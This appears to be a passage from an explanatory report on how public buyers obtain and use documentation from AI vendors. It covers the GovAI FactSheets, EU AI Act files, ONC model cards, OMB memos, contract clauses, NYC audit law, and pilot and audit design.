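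*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018), which Kuehnert and colleagues cite, provides an earlier baseline for government. It found that 42 US agencies lacked basic facts about their own systems, including the training data. Agencies are now better at asking. More than 600 public organisations belong to the GovAI Coalition, and a buyer can send a vendor 23 ready-made questions before signing. Vendors often explain clearly what the product is for, but more than half of those in the 2026 study gave little or no useful information about training data, one of the main gaps in 2018. The comparison is loose because records requests show what an agency has on file, while a FactSheet contains only what the vendor chose to write. An agency may know more than the form suggests if it asked further questions during the purchase.

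### Whether a thin answer can still be useful

Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works better as the start of a conversation than as proof of a product's quality. People expect such proof, they argue, but a voluntary public form is badly suited to providing it. Both vendors and agencies described using the form to start conversations. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it.

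TechBetter advises agencies to judge a completed form by whether it tells them enough to start a useful discussion, and not to expect a vendor to reveal everything at once. It advises vendors to stop treating the form as a brochure and to use it to show that they can give substantive answers later.

A buyer can treat a vague answer as a reason to ask a more specific question. The answers below come from real FactSheets, and the follow-up questions are examples of what an agency might ask.

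| What the vendor wrote | What the buyer could ask next |
|---|---|
| It trained the model on "tens of thousands of images" | Where and when did you collect them, and who labelled them? |
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | How many responses did you check, who judged them, and what went wrong in the other 10%? |
| Results "totally depend on the use case" | This is our use case. Where have you tested the product on something similar, and what happened? |
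| It manages bias through mandatory human review | Who does the review, what do they see, and how often do they change a result? |

A buyer can ask these questions without training in machine learning, but may need help with the replies. A vendor that can't answer them probably hasn't run the test or doesn't know its own data.

The evidence that such conversations work is fairly weak. It comes from interviews with people who were already active in the Coalition, many of whom the researchers reached through personal connections. The researchers did not follow purchases to see whether vendors later gave better answers, or whether agencies that asked more questions got better products.

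The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some independent evidence that persistent questions from someone who understands the subject can produce more information. After Wan and colleagues sent developers their initial scores, the developers clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 of the 100 items on average. Their scores rose by almost ten points, mostly because of these changes. However, the researchers had expert staff, spent a year on the project and were about to publish a ranking. A housing office with one purchasing officer has none of these advantages, but it does have a contract to offer, so its influence is greatest before it signs.

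Vendors may speak more freely in a meeting than on a form because they fear public-records requests, but a spoken answer gives the buyer little to rely on if it turns out to be wrong. If the arrears vendor says on a call that it tested the model on a city left out of training, the housing office should ask for that statement and the catch rate in writing. The vendor might then become vague again, but a written summary that gives the result and the test population without the method would protect most of what vendors say they want to keep secret.

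The Coalition has also discussed a "stamp of approval" for vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend basing any quality certificate on other checks, such as audits and trial runs, as well as FactSheet answers. They also suggest that agencies share their experience as customers. For example, the housing office could call another county that already uses the arrears software and ask how many of the flagged tenants actually fell behind. That county isn't selling the software, but it can answer only if it has kept track.

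## What laws and purchasing rules oblige vendors to hand over

Vendors fill in FactSheets and answer buyers' questions largely by choice. Some laws and purchasing rules require disclosure, but they differ in who receives the information. A vendor may have to give a regulator a full account of its tests but give the buyer little more than a user guide.

### The regulator's file and the buyer's instructions

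The EU's AI Act makes this division for systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone software for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing who qualifies for public assistance, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. Arrears software that only produces a call list would probably not be on the list of purposes, but it could well be covered if a European housing office used the same scores to decide who keeps a housing subsidy.

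Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to write a technical file for authorities, with the contents listed in Annex IV. Article 13 requires the vendor to give the deployer instructions for use.

| Subject | Technical file, for authorities | Instructions for use, for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Procedures, test data and their main characteristics, measures, test logs, and dated and signed test reports | The accuracy to expect, the measures behind it, and known circumstances that could change it |
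| Results for groups | Accuracy for the people or groups the system is meant for, and possible discriminatory effects | Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" |
| Training data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning | Requirements for input data, or other relevant information on the datasets, "when appropriate" |
| Design | What the system optimises for, with the main assumptions and trade-offs | The intended purpose |
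| Interpretation of outputs | An assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Those measures, and information for interpreting outputs "where applicable" |
| Parts from other companies | Which ready-trained models or tools the vendor used, and how | No matching item |

Suppose the arrears software counted as high-risk. The file would have to describe the five random folds, so an inspector could see that the training data included tenants from the same cities as the test tenants. The instructions would need to include only the result and any circumstances known to affect it. A vendor that had measured 64% in cities left out of training would know of one such circumstance, and would find it hard to justify instructions that mentioned only 80%. But a vendor that never ran this second test would have nothing to add to the 80%, and the housing office couldn't tell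 from the instructions that the test was missing.

Instructions for use could omit the labelling rule in the same way. In the hospital product that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, the model predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. The vendor would have to disclose this in a technical file, under both design and labelling. The instructions for use might state only the purpose, such as finding patients who need extra help, which is the description that concealed the problem. A hospital could argue that the label is "relevant information" about the training data, but the vendor first decides what is appropriate to include.

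It may also be a long time before anyone outside the vendor reads the file, because for most stand-alone systems the vendor assesses its own compliance before the sale. The vendor must keep the file for ten years and give it to an authority that makes a reasoned request, and the authority must protect any trade secrets in it. A deployer has no equivalent right to demand the file. It can still ask, since the Act doesn't stop a vendor from sharing its own documents, and the vendor can less easily object that answering would take too much work when it has to write the file anyway.

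The Act also addresses vendors that say they know nothing about the model underneath their product. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, including, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have longer to comply for models already on the market. The documentation goes to the vendor, so the buyer of a chatbot gets it only if the vendor passes it on.

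### What the buyer owes in turn

Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

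Many of these duties depend on what the vendor wrote. If half of the county's records had no employment status, the housing office couldn't recognise a problem unless the instructions explained how the model treats blanks. A vague manual leaves the deployer with a duty it can't perform well, and a deployer that had accepted the manual without asking questions would be in a weak position.

Article 86 gives some people affected by decisions based on the output of most of the listed high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A phone call to Ms Ward is unlikely to qualify, but a refusal to renew her subsidy might.

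A chart of Shapley values would answer only part of Ms Ward's question. It shows how the model reached 50%, but she is entitled to an explanation of the decision, including how much weight the officer gave the score and what else the officer considered. Only the office knows those things. It depends on the vendor to explain the model's part, although Article 86 makes the office alone responsible for giving Ms Ward an explanation.

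In 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in products. If a buyer signs a three-year contract for a stand-alone system in December 2026, the duties will not apply during the first year. The Act also largely exempts systems that are on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Where the duties do not apply, a buyer that wants these documents has to require them in the contract.

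### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

For US hospitals, software developers must make a fixed list of facts available to users, a more specific requirement than the AI Act's instructions for use. This requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies software for electronic health records. Developers take part voluntarily, but almost every non-federal acute care hospital and about three in four office-based physicians use certified software, according to an ONC report cited in a letter to the agency from the California Department of Justice (2026).

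In January 2024, ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that dealt with predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. From January 2025, a developer that supplied such a tool with certified software had to disclose 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as covering the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. ONC and others called this disclosure a model card or a nutrition label.

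This list would have answered many of the questions hospitals had about Epic's first sepsis model. It covered external validation separately, so a developer couldn't give a single accuracy figure without explaining where it came from. The certified software also had to let a limited group of users write or revise the attributes, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A hospital could therefore have added results from its own patients alongside the developer's.

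Some hospitals made the list of 31 attributes part of their purchasing process. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on governing AI in hospitals, requires the attributes on its checklist for new clinical tools. It warns that a vendor that can't supply them does not comply with federal certification and passes the risk on to the hospital. It also applies the list to tools that hospitals build themselves, and reports that several large academic medical centres adopted the model card as their own format.

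ONC also promoted the cards. In December 2024, its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "Show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, the agency proposed abolishing the cards.

The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026). The final rule, HTI-5, was published in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026), but it still dropped the model card requirement. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep their risk practices and the attributes up to date (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory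 Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

### The dispute over who reads the cards

The California letter sets out and answers the four reasons ONC gave in the proposed rule for removing the requirement. ONC said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that the expected benefits had not appeared. It also said that oversight was uneven because technology companies outside the certification programme had no such duty, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers. Nonalgorithmic reports similar reasons in the final rule, including that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It adds another reason, that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

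The first reason is strong when applied to clinicians. A nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether to examine the patient, and she can't learn that from a description of the training data. Even Nonalgorithmic, which opposes the change, accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside.

ONC also wrote that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening, recording or changing an attribute. Healthcare Dive reports that ONC also had no public evidence that the rule had improved patient care, for example by "removing deficient or untested algorithms" or prompting hospitals to test algorithms on local data. The lack of public evidence is a weaker argument than it looks, because hospitals have little reason to report publicly that a committee read a document or turned down a product.

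ONC published its proposal on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duty took effect. It also wanted to stop certifying another function, the reconciliation of medication lists from different providers. For that function, the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) cited developers' test reports for 2024, which showed that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. The 2024 reports couldn't include comparable figures for a requirement that began in 2025. ONC could have required developers to count how often users opened the attributes, then waited for a year or two of figures.

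Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments on removing the cards opposed it. Some argued that the agency had considered the wrong readers, because a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety staff are the ones who use the cards. A committee that reviews a few dozen tools a year can spend an afternoon on each, and can respond to what it reads by refusing a product or demanding a local test. The handbook's checklist supports this account. So does the fact that Michigan's researchers came to test the Epic model through a staff member responsible for overseeing such tools.

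California reported that many of the hospitals questioned in an inquiry its Attorney General opened in August 2022 relied on vendors' own assessments that their tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built the models, because important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

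These answers show that hospitals needed information, but they are weaker evidence that the cards supplied it, since the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Few people would call it unimportant, and the respondents belonged to an organisation committed to it. The use of the Coalition's own model card in 36 health systems is better evidence of demand, because adopting it took some effort.

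Neither side has shown whether the cards changed what hospitals bought. ONC makes the stronger case about clinicians, but its opponents are more convincing about committees. If committees are the main readers, it would make more sense to move the cards to the purchasing file than to drop them because clinicians don't read them. That would keep the information and save developers the cost of building screens for clinicians. California similarly urged the agency to revise the cards instead of abolishing them.

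ONC's complaint about uneven oversight deserves more weight than its critics give it. A hospital comparing a sepsis alert from a health-record developer with one from an independent start-up could count on getting a model card only for the first. A developer that disclosed a weakness might lose the sale to one that disclosed nothing. California replied that the government should not base its standard on the least regulated company. That is reasonable as policy, but ONC can certify only the software that developers submit to it, so on its own it could make the rules more even only by relaxing them.

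The estimated saving of $1.55 billion doesn't show how much of a burden the cards are, because it covers all the criteria that the rule removes or revises, many of which concern old technology. It is also the value today of savings that continue indefinitely; Pennic gives the annual figure as $108.1 million. Some of the cost of the cards will move to hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. That duty will continue after 28 December, but the certification rules will no longer require developers to provide the information without being asked. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

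Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to require a new set with every model update. Developers have already prepared this material for existing tools, so supplying it should take little work. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital has less influence over a major supplier. Under the federal rule, the small hospital had been getting the same card as everyone else.

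A card also can't replace records of what a tool does in use. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and pays vendors partly from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them, so the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this from government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit.

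### What US federal agencies must request

The US government also influences what vendors disclose through its own purchasing. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, its general memorandum on how federal agencies should buy AI. One provision restricts vendors from training their commercial products on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

A second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), contains a more detailed list of documents. It requires agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a large language model, even when the model is one part of a larger product.

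| What the agency must request | What a buyer can learn from it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the developer forbids | Whether the product suits the buyer's own use |
| Model, system or data cards | How the developer trained the model, its known risks and its benchmark scores | Results on the buyer's kind of question |
| Resources for users | How to operate the product properly | How often it fails when people do so |
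| A channel for feedback | Where to report a bad output | What the vendor will do about it, and how soon |

A vendor could meet most of this minimum by forwarding pages from the model developer's website. According to the memorandum, vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card, and many agencies buy through resellers, who can supply only what the developer gives them.

Agencies may ask for more when the planned use justifies it. They can request, for example, the results and methods of bias tests, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes a reseller has made. Asking for test methods as well as results demands more than most of the answers provided on the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied.

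M-26-04 implements an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Agencies use the documents to judge whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, which is a much narrower purpose than checking its general quality. Truthfulness matters to any buyer of a chatbot, and a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly to compare offers if they announce this in the tender. But nothing in the minimum list would show whether a chatbot gives correct answers about one agency's rules. The memorandum covers predictive models, such as the arrears software, only if an agency decides to apply it to them.

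Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Ordinary buyers lose little without the weights. A housing manager could learn nothing from billions of numbers, and an outside specialist can usually test a product by running it. The risk is that vendors will define "sensitive" too broadly and withhold test results, outcome definitions and the number of cases in a test, none of which are model weights.

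The memorandum's remedy may be its most useful feature for other buyers. Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a failure to comply. A vendor that only fills in the FactSheet for a public registry faces no such consequence. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum, dated 11 December 2025, expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It does not bind states, counties or private firms.

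### Getting the documents by contract

A buyer not covered by these rules can write the same duties into a contract with the vendor. Several organisations have published terms or procedures for this, which are useful at different stages of a purchase.

The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers go furthest in giving buyers the documentation that regulators can see, rather than only instructions for use. An expert community supported by the European Commission updated them in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for others. The full version requires the supplier to deliver the technical documentation along with the instructions for use. The supplier must also help the public body explain to people how the system reached a particular result, which would help an office that owed Ms Ward an explanation under Article 86. The clauses are voluntary, and a supplier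 can refuse them or raise its price.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published model clauses that also cover sellers who use AI to deliver some other service, such as a consultancy that uses a chatbot to draft a report on tenants' needs. The buyer wouldn't think to ask for a model card in that case because it wouldn't know that the seller was using AI.

The GovAI Coalition offers a vendor agreement that public agencies can adapt and attach to a purchase. The agreement complements the FactSheet, which on its own is only a set of statements. If the housing office attaches the completed FactSheet to the contract and requires the vendor to warrant that it is accurate, a false answer about testing becomes a breach of contract.

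IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from a professional body for engineers, sets out a procedure for public buyers rather than contract clauses. The steps are defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring performance. It makes sense to define the problem first because an office that hasn't decided what it means by "arrears" can't judge whether the vendor's definition is suitable. But the buyer has to carry out these steps, and an office with one purchasing officer may need help from a larger agency.

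For the arrears software, a short clause could cover the most important facts:

> Before delivery, the vendor will state in writing how it defined arrears, which places and dates its records cover, how it divided them for testing, and the catch rate and number of true cases in each part. The vendor will update this statement before any change to the model takes effect. The office may show the statement to an outside adviser who agrees to keep it confidential. If the vendor does not supply the statement, or supplies one that is materially false, the office may withhold payment and end the contract without penalty.

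A lawyer would need to fit this clause to local law, and a county can't promise more secrecy than its public-records law allows. The clause requires the vendor to provide results and definitions, but not its methods. A vendor could comply by reporting a poor result, so the office would still have to decide beforehand the lowest catch rate it would accept.

### State and city laws, and the choice of measure

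Colorado tried to give both private and public buyers a statutory right to documentation. Its 2024 AI law required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers summaries of the training data, known limitations, the system's purpose, how the developer had evaluated it, and how to use and monitor it. Developers also had to supply what deployers would need for their own impact assessments, subject to protection for trade secrets. All of this would go directly to the buyer, unlike the EU's technical file. The legislature then postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and there have been repeated attempts to revise the law, so a buyer should check the text in force before citing the duty to a vendor.

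Colorado's list, like the FactSheet, left vendors to choose how to report performance. New York City took the opposite approach with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before its use, and must publish a summary. The city's rules fix the measure. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

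Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 80 of 400 women (20%) and 125 of 500 men (25%), the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.80. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. A vendor can't replace this figure with a claim such as "high fairness in internal tests", and a reader can compare two products without deciding which measure to trust.

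The fixed measure is also narrow. A tool that picked candidates at random would be useless for hiring, yet its ratio would be close to 1.00 for every large group. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no figure for how well the chosen candidates perform. An employer using a tool for the first time may also rely on an audit of other employers' applicant data. That employer then has the same problem as the housing office with its five cities.

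Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

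The city has not found many breaches either. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 reported that the city department that enforces the law had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A city or state could apply the same idea, with a different measure, to predictive software that public agencies buy. It could require vendors to report the catch rate and the share of correct flags at the default threshold, tested on people from a place not used in training, with the number of true cases beside each figure. The arrears vendor would then have to report 64%, and its competitors would have to report their own figures, which would remove much of the penalty for being the first to disclose a modest result. To avoid New York's problem, the rule would also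 have to make vendors state publicly any exemption they claim, so that buyers could tell exempt vendors from those that had failed to comply.

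## Whether documentation lets a buyer oversee the system

Suppose a law or a contract makes the arrears vendor report its 64%. The housing office then has a better document, but it needs more than a document to oversee the software. The argument that documentation gives a buyer oversight has five premises:

- The vendor has the relevant information.
- The vendor discloses it truthfully.
- Someone at the buyer reads it and understands it.
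- The buyer can check it against independent evidence.
- The buyer has the power to act on what it finds.

The argument that documentation lets a buyer oversee the system can fail if even one of its premises is false. For example, an office that fully understands a warning gains little from it if it can't change the software or leave the contract.

### What vendors know and what they say

Vendors often know too little about their products to fill in the forms completely. Many build on another company's model and have never seen its training data. *Fairness Theatre* describes an Ontario college that built its early warning model on a platform that automatically prepares the data and picks the algorithm. The college's data scientists could see little of this process and could not change the algorithm. A vendor that uses such a platform may be unable to explain parts of its product.

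A vendor also can't know how its product will perform in a place where nobody has tried it. Some of the vendors studied by Kuehnert and colleagues used the FactSheet to point out that performance depends heavily on the buyer's setting, data and instructions to the model. A vendor can still report a test from a named place and list what it hasn't tested, so the buyer knows what to test.

Vendors sometimes withhold what they know. Employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* said vendors had refused to give accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. None of the 39 GovAI FactSheets got the top mark for evaluation. The cases against Pieces and Workado suggest published figures can mislead.

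TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* points out that documentation can be entirely true when written and still mislead a buyer if the vendor later changes the model, its instructions or its filters.

Vendors sometimes benefit from being candid. One vendor of autonomous drones told a city about places where its technology was inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of them. Another vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that sharing more with state and local governments had brought it better opportunities. A contract can strengthen the incentive to be candid by making a specific false statement a breach.

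### Whether anyone reads the documents

The city interviews are the most direct evidence on how buyers handle this information. Between December 2023 and June 2024, researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly in technology departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They compared the answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Staff in smaller cities felt less prepared, so the typical local government may be worse off than these interviews suggest.

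In many purchases, there was no document to read. A competitive purchase usually involved written proposals, scoring by a committee and a negotiated contract, but most AI reached the cities by other routes. Employees could buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, sign up for free ones, accept donations or join another government's contract without renegotiating it. An IT leader in one city struggled to find out about cheap purchases before departments made them. Cities set price limits to focus on risky purchases, but price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. The same IT leader recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

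Vendors regularly switch on AI in software that a buyer already has, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge, according to an account on Wired-Gov of a workshop about buying AI. New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Those reports would leave out any AI that a vendor switched on without the agency's knowledge.

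When vendors did supply information, staff often didn't know how to interpret it. One privacy specialist asked how her department was supposed to tell whether a vendor's R-squared value (a measure of how closely predictions match outcomes) was good. Others didn't know which questions to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

Federal agencies have similar trouble despite their greater resources. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, examined 13 purchases at four agencies. Officials buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims said a shortage of technical experts had made it hard to set criteria for comparing vendors.

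However, a buyer may need only one person who understands the documents, as long as that person sees every purchase. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review by IT staff, which can also cover free and cheap tools. One ran its review through the online system that handled all its purchases, so staff were fairly confident of catching any AI. Reviewers would still need a standard to judge by. Several employees wanted clear thresholds for acceptable performance, which existing guides leave to each city by design.

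### Whether the buyer can check and act

Cities had to sign a contract before they could use software behind a paywall, so they couldn't test the vendor's claims before buying. After the purchase, vendors often supplied no evaluation results. The vendor of a gunshot detection system neither shared evaluations nor explained how to carry one out, so city staff developed their own measures.

This example also shows that a buyer can produce evidence without the vendor's help. One official welcomed the chance, because a city that sets its own criteria doesn't depend on results the vendor has selected. But seven of the 19 employees thought the vendor should be responsible for monitoring and audits.

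Evidence is of limited use to a buyer with little power over the vendor. Some cities struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software they depended on. Another city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Reviewers' authority within the city also mattered. One IT director turned down a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She could do this because her city required an AI review before any such purchase. In other cities, reviewers had no say in the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

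*Fairness Theatre* examines how much a buyer can correct when it controls only a system's outputs. The researchers couldn't experiment on the Ontario college's real system, so they built a replica, using records of 168,550 first-semester students, to predict who would complete their programme within the permitted time. They then treated the replica as sealed, as a vendor's contract might require. They tested six published methods for making results fairer between groups without changing the model, using 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of training and adjustment.

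| What the method tried to equalise | Effect on that measure | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system correctly recognised successful men and women | The gap almost closed | The system missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41% |
| Results for domestic and international students | The gap widened | The system missed 77% of struggling international students, up from 56% |
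| The share of each group rated likely to succeed | The shares came close together | The system flagged about half of all students, when advisers could handle roughly 8% to 25% |

Two of the six methods widened the gap between domestic and international students because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already rated 92% of them as likely to succeed, compared with 76% of domestic students. When the researchers chose the disadvantaged group by its results instead of its size, one method narrowed the gap from 16 points to 9 but missed more of the struggling domestic students, and the other had no effect.

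The college could have spotted this mistaken assumption from its own figures, so lack of access to the model doesn't explain every failure. The study covers only one college and a replica. It didn't include a buyer that could retrain the model, so it can't show how much more such a buyer would achieve. Even that buyer would face some trade-offs, because no method can satisfy every common definition of fairness when groups succeed at different rates. Still, a buyer has good reason to count the people the system misses as well as check its fairness score.

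The college's definition of success was also a problem because it grouped students who transferred elsewhere with those who failed. Documentation could alert a buyer to such a definition, but someone would have to retrain the model to change what it predicts.

### Perfect documents or unlimited testing

Comparing two invented counties helps separate what documents contribute from what testing does. Ashby has complete and truthful documents, but its contract forbids testing and has no early exit. Birch has no documents, but it can run any test before and after signing.

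| Ability | Ashby (perfect documents) | Birch (unlimited testing) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Yes, if it reads the documents before signing, though it can't confirm the results for its own tenants | Yes, using results for its own tenants, though it can't check the vendor's right to the data |
| Test | No | Yes |
| Monitor | Partly, by comparing flags with its rent ledger | Yes, but it has to create its own baseline |
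| Correct | Only its own records and procedures | Its own records and procedures, with tests to show whether a change helped |
| Stop | No | Only if its contract allows it |

Birch is in a better position than Ashby. Ashby might read that the catch rate fell to 52% in one city, suspect that the same is happening to its own tenants, and still have to pay for the software until the contract ends. But testing alone doesn't give Birch the right to end its contract early either.

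Birch would still benefit from documents. Suppose the software fails for a group that makes up one in 5,000 tenants, such as people who take over a tenancy when a partner dies. With 4,000 tenants, Birch has a 45% chance of having no such case in its records, and rerunning the software on those records would not change that. A vendor whose customers have 500,000 tenants in total would expect about 100 such cases. Birch could invent test cases, but it would have to think of this situation to include it.

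Documents can also list the uses that the vendor excludes. One line could warn Birch that scores for new tenants are unreliable, which it might otherwise notice only after using them. Tests also cover only the version that Birch ran. If the vendor replaces the model in March without telling anyone, Birch has to keep retesting or wait for errors to appear.

Finally, Birch needs something to compare its results with. If it measures a catch rate of 64%, it can't tell whether that is normal for the product in a new place or a sign that its ledger feed is broken. The vendor's results for each of the five cities would help it decide.

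### A pilot on past cases

The housing office can get much of Birch's advantage from a pilot on its own past tenants. It would write down its definition of arrears (four weeks' rent owed), take the ledger as it stood on 1 January, remove anything staff entered later, and have the software score every tenant. It would then compare the flags with the tenants who had fallen behind by 30 June. The vendor shouldn't see those outcomes beforehand. According to GAO, federal guidance similarly says that test data for independent evaluations should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to the data in real use.

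The pilot has to be large enough. The margin of error depends on the number of true cases, n, and the catch rate, c:

Margin (95%) = 1.96 × √( c × (1 − c) / n )

| | 500 tenants | All 4,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who fell behind | 20 | 160 |
| Flagged if the catch rate is 80% | 16 | 128 |
| Flagged if the catch rate is 64% | About 13 | About 102 |
| Margin around a result of 80% | 17.5 points either way | 6 points either way |
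| Chance that a model with a true rate of 64% scores 80% or more | 1 in 10 | Under 1 in 10,000 |

With 500 tenants, the difference between the brochure's figure and the more realistic one is about three people, so only the larger pilot can reliably distinguish 80% from 64%. Scoring another 3,500 past tenants should take little extra work once the office has prepared the data, but the vendor may charge for it. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises buyers to get separate prices for a pilot and for full use.

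Even the full pilot is too small for some questions. About 480 county tenants are over 75, and if 4% of them fall behind, the office has only 19 cases in that group. It could add data from earlier half-years, but many of the tenants would be the same people, and conditions may have changed.

Past help from officers can also distort the results. If a call in February kept a tenant out of arrears, a correct flag will count as a false alarm in the pilot. The Ontario researchers had the same problem because they had no record of which students had received support.

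The office needs a live trial under a small contract to learn how officers will use the flags and whether their calls prevent arrears, because a pilot on old records can't show either. GAO reports that officials running Maven, a US defence programme that analyses images to identify potential targets, gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

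Another agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped software that looked for signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey responses before putting it into production. Officials had decided that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. These cases show that early testing can inform a purchase and that an agency can stop in time, but they don't show how often pilots prevent bad purchases.

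### Independent audits and shared evaluation

An office with one purchasing officer may prefer to have a specialist check the software. The buyer should find out who pays that specialist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that in most outside audits of algorithms, the audited organisation pays the auditor, who has a reason to avoid upsetting a client. The paper rates this arrangement as more independent than a company's self-review, but less independent than an audit in which another party appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

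The quality of an audit also depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who can only enter tenants' details and read the scores cannot tell whether the vendor trained and tested the system on people from the same city. Seeing the model and its files would help, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that this is not enough if nobody has verified that the files are genuine.

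The paper raises a further problem for audits carried out by AI. If the auditing system and the product are built on the same model, they may have the same blind spots. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss 5.5%:

Both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

Here p is the chance that a given check misses a fault, and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The second check is then much less useful than it appears.

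Even a competent, independent audit can leave out what a buyer needs to know. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, for example, that New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software cover only bias by race and gender.

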